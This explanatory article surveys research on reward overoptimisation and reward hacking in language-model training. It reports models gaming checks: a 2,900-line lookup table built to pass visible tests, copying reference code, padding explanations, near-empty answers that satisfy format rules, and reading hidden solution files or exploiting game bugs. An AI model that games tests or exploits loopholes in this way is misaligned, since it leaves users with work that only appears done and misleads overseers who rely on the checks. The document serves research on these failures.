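| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The average proxy score rises with every row, since the proxy's highest rating among 60,000 answers is unlikely to be lower than its highest among 1,000. Only the gold score shows that choosing from more answers did harm. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

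For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). This method uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so the two methods have different safe distances.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and fell more gently. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. The size of the language model made less difference. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger networks exploited their proxies more, and two sizes are too few to settle whether larger language models do too.

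The KL penalty did not raise the gold score a model reached at a given distance. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the language model then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. If the proxy's rating were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimisation would partly select for answers overrated by chance. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise.

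The frozen reward models in the Atari experiments failed in much the same way, and new comparisons help here too. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, with α and β unchanged, the additional gain under the reinforcement-learning formula would be βd ln k. With β = 0.25, d = 4 and four stages, the gain is about 1.4. Gao and colleagues derived the formula for this gain from their fitted curve and did not test it.

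The gold model was also a learned reward model and had its own errors. If people had preferred answers that only looked correct, the gold model would have learned to score those answers highly, and its score would have kept rising as they became more common. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the gold labels and what people intend, and give the example of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp. Their curves therefore measure the error in the estimate but not the error in the rule. The gold score is "true" only in the sense that they used it as the standard for comparison, as Christiano and colleagues used the Atari score.

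### Newer curves

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and KL).

Once the KL exceeds about ln M, further drift adds risk without adding gain. They tested the dependence on M by varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and small proxies. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. Plain ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise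 it by only about 40 percent.

Some developers now use rubrics, which combine a written reward with a learned one. People or programs write a list of criteria for each question, and a language model judges whether an answer meets them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers to a separate set of medical questions.

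Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak within 600 steps. A judge whose errors changed as the answers changed could produce this pattern, which is a weakness of using a model as the standard. A judge that was always too strict by the same amount could not produce it, because its score would still rise and fall with quality.

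Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion always counted toward the reward. With this change, the final score in science was about 53 percent instead of 46, but it still fell well below its peak.

A stronger training judge also reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured the share of criteria marked as newly met by the training judge that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With a stronger training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent, and HealthBench scores were still rising at the end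 of training.

However, strong models that compared answers without seeing the rubric preferred those from before training, even though the better judge had supervised the training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The better judge had reduced the error in the estimate, but the rubrics still rewarded too narrow a set of qualities.

### Whether a game score has such a curve

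An agent that trains on a game's score and learns well gets a higher score, so more training need not make the score fall. The intended outcome can fall, but this shows only if someone measures it separately. An invented training run in Parcel Street illustrates the difference:

| Stage of training | Score under the written rule | Houses with a parcel at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 2 of 5 |
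| Middle | 70 | 5 of 5 |
| Late | 200 | at most 1 of 5 |

The score in the second column rises throughout, while the number of houses served, in the third, peaks in the middle and then falls sharply. They behave like Gao and colleagues' proxy and gold scores, respectively. Pan and colleagues could detect real declines of this kind with hand-written proxies because they had a second function to measure.

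An experiment therefore cannot show overoptimisation if it plots only the score or only a learned reward model's ratings. The well-known overoptimisation curves come from work on learned reward models largely because those researchers expected the reward to be wrong and looked for something to check it against.

A learned reward still differs in that errors in its estimates alone can produce such a curve, even when the judges want exactly the right thing.

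### How DeepSeek used both kinds of reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models on both written and learned rewards. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that it used only written rules for mathematics, programming and logic. A program compared the model's final answer with the known one, or ran its code against tests. DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for these tasks because it had found that large-scale training against them led to reward hacking, and because retraining them was expensive.

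DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained only with rewards from written rules, and its score on the 2024 questions of a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The rules covered the final answer and some formatting, not readability. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered programming performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

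No program can check whether a general answer is helpful, so DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had judged. When DeepSeek trained with this reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. DeepSeek therefore used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

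This is imperfect evidence of overoptimisation in a model that people use. Codeforces measures programming, which the helpfulness reward was never meant to capture. The fall therefore shows damage to a skill that DeepSeek wanted to keep, but it doesn't show that the answers became less helpful.

In training R1-Zero and in the first stage for R1, DeepSeek also replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how far the model could move between replacements, but not in total.

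### What automatic checks have in common with scores

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Like a game's scoring rule, it is human-readable and normally gives the same verdict every time. It also covers only what its author chose to test. If the tests for a sorting program use three lists, a program that stores those three lists in sorted order passes without sorting anything.

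In the *SpecBench* experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that one agent had built a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the visible test inputs. Other failures were less blatant, such as features that worked separately but not together. Giving agents more attempts did not close the gap between results on the visible and hidden tests, and the worst cases often grew worse.

*Kevin* (2025) describes a model learning to write fast programs for graphics processors. Early versions often copied or called the reference code they were supposed to replace. A stronger base model did this less, but sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the one worth speeding up unchanged. The researchers then gave no reward to any answer that still used the standard library's functions.

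### A check against exact answers

Studies of automatic checks usually rely on a second test or judge that may also be wrong. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task small enough that a program can compute the right answer for every case. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool the agent tries to use and the sensitivity of the data. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determined each decision.

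A language model with about 4 billion parameters had to explain these decisions by naming the features responsible. The true reward combined precision, the share of named features that mattered, with recall, how much of a sufficient set of reasons the model named. One of the faulty checks, the sufficiency proxy, tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so naming extra features could not lower the score.

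In one late explanation, the model named eight features when three settled the decision. If only those three matter, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1. The usual way of combining them gives

2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) ≈ 0.55,

while the sufficiency proxy gives full marks.

| Reward used in training | Result on that reward | True faithfulness, 96 held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 0.731 |
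| Exact reward | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Anyone who saw only the training numbers would have thought the proxy worked better than the exact reward. Faithfulness fell modestly under the proxy, from 0.731 to 0.667, but training on the exact reward would have raised it to 0.871, so the faulty check left it about 0.2 lower than it could have been.

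A check on the decision alone failed differently, because the model soon got every decision right. All its answers then earned the same reward, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. When Arunkumar and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead, the trained model performed about as well as one trained with the exact reward. So in this task, a learned judge was safer than one of the written checks.

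They could predict the type of failure before training by testing each check on pairs of prepared explanations. The sufficiency proxy ranked the worse explanation higher in 20.8 percent of pairs, and the decision-only check did so in 50.4 percent, which is about chance. In ten repetitions under varied conditions, the sufficiency proxy did some harm every time and clear harm in seven, but the amount varied. These results come from small models explaining rule-based decisions, so results on other tasks may differ.

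### When accuracy falls as the reward rises

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when a check that accepts some wrong answers makes a model less accurate. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on automatic checks. Suppose the check accepts a share p of the model's answers, and a share q of those accepted are wrong. If the check never rejects a correct answer, then

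accuracy = p × (1 − q).

If acceptance rises from 50 to 80 percent while the share of errors rises from 20 to 60 percent, accuracy falls from 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent to 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 percent. Over a short stretch of training, accuracy falls when

p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p).

The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the accuracy gained from more acceptance.

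When an automatic check accepts a wrong answer, it rewards that answer as much as a correct one, so training can make such errors more common. The more common they are, the more they influence training. In a simple simulation, accuracy improved steadily when errors made up 10 percent of accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell when they made up 30 percent, and fell throughout when they made up half.

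For the same reason, a developer can't tell from training records alone whether all the accepted answers were correct or many were wrong. The answers, the verdicts and every update to the model would be identical in both cases. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitoring program can tell the two cases apart if it has only those records. It needs outside information, such as a second test or a person who knows the right answer. In CoastRunners, people got that information by watching the boat.

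In their language-model test, a small model had to replace digits in a sequence, but the check covered only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and others wrong. After training, the check accepted 99.4 percent of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, accuracy reached 95.2 percent. The hint encouraged the mistake, and earlier training had included examples of it, so these figures show how large the gap between acceptance and accuracy can get, not its usual size.

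### Instructions followed to the letter

Programs can also check some instructions about the form of an answer, such as a required word or a length limit. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that a model could pass such a check while barely answering the question. Asked for an explanation with exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit. Without the number requirement, it gave a full explanation.

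They trained models on these checks in five configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The average share of conditions met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. The average quality of the answers, which a language model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Three published pairs of OLMo 3 models also showed more conditions met and lower quality after reinforcement learning. OLMo 3's training also included other tasks, so the instruction checks may not account for the whole change.

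Yoon and colleagues repaired the reward by adding a bonus for answers that were, according to the starting model, reasonably likely replies to the question itself. They capped the bonus because rewarding likelihood without limit produced repetitive text. With the bonus, the models met 34.64 percent of conditions and quality stayed at 4.59. The researchers gave up some of the gain on the written check to keep answers useful, and they used a learned model to cover what the check had left out.

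### Games with planted loopholes

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, put language models into text games such as Wordle, together with a mock file system that contained deliberate loopholes. Because the researchers had planted them, a program could record every use without relying on a judge. They tested 12 models on four loopholes, letting each play three games in a row:

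| Loophole | Average share of runs in which a model used it |
|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| A hidden file with the solution | 12.7% |
| A file that can change what the opponent reads | 3.8% |

The overall rate was 17.2 percent, and individual models ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate experiment, most of the five models used loopholes more often as the puzzles became harder.

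Opening a file is not obviously cheating if the instructions give only the rules of the game. Roth and colleagues tried prompts that explicitly forbade hacking and unintended behaviour. These prompts reduced the rate of hacking but not to zero, so misunderstanding explains only part of the behaviour. Roth and colleagues did not train models in these games, so the results measure tendencies the models already had.

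Models can carry such habits from one task to another. *Countdown-Code* reports that models that had learned to exploit its flawed check also cheated on two collections of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. They cheated less on LeetCode, whose problems are harder. A hard task makes honest success less likely, which can encourage cheating, but it may also make the shortcut harder to carry out. This could explain why the result seems to conflict with those from the text games.

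### Where the line belongs

The claim that games have true rewards and language models have learned ones treats two separate distinctions as one. Either kind of agent can train on either kind of reward:

| | Written reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Game | The CoastRunners score | Judgements about keeping level with other cars in Enduro |
| Language model | Unit tests and answer matching | DeepSeek's helpfulness model |

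Whether a reward is written or learned does not determine whether it is sound. On a single task, Arunkumar and colleagues found that one written reward made explanations more faithful, another made them less faithful, and a language-model judge did not make them less faithful. The effect depended on whether the reward ranked better explanations above worse ones, including the padded explanations that training produced.

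Whether an automatic check is a true reward also depends on what people want from the answer. If someone needs only the solution to a mathematics problem, matching the final answer is close to a true reward, like the result of a game of Go. The same check is a proxy if a student needs to follow the working, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero could pass it with reasoning that switched between two languages.
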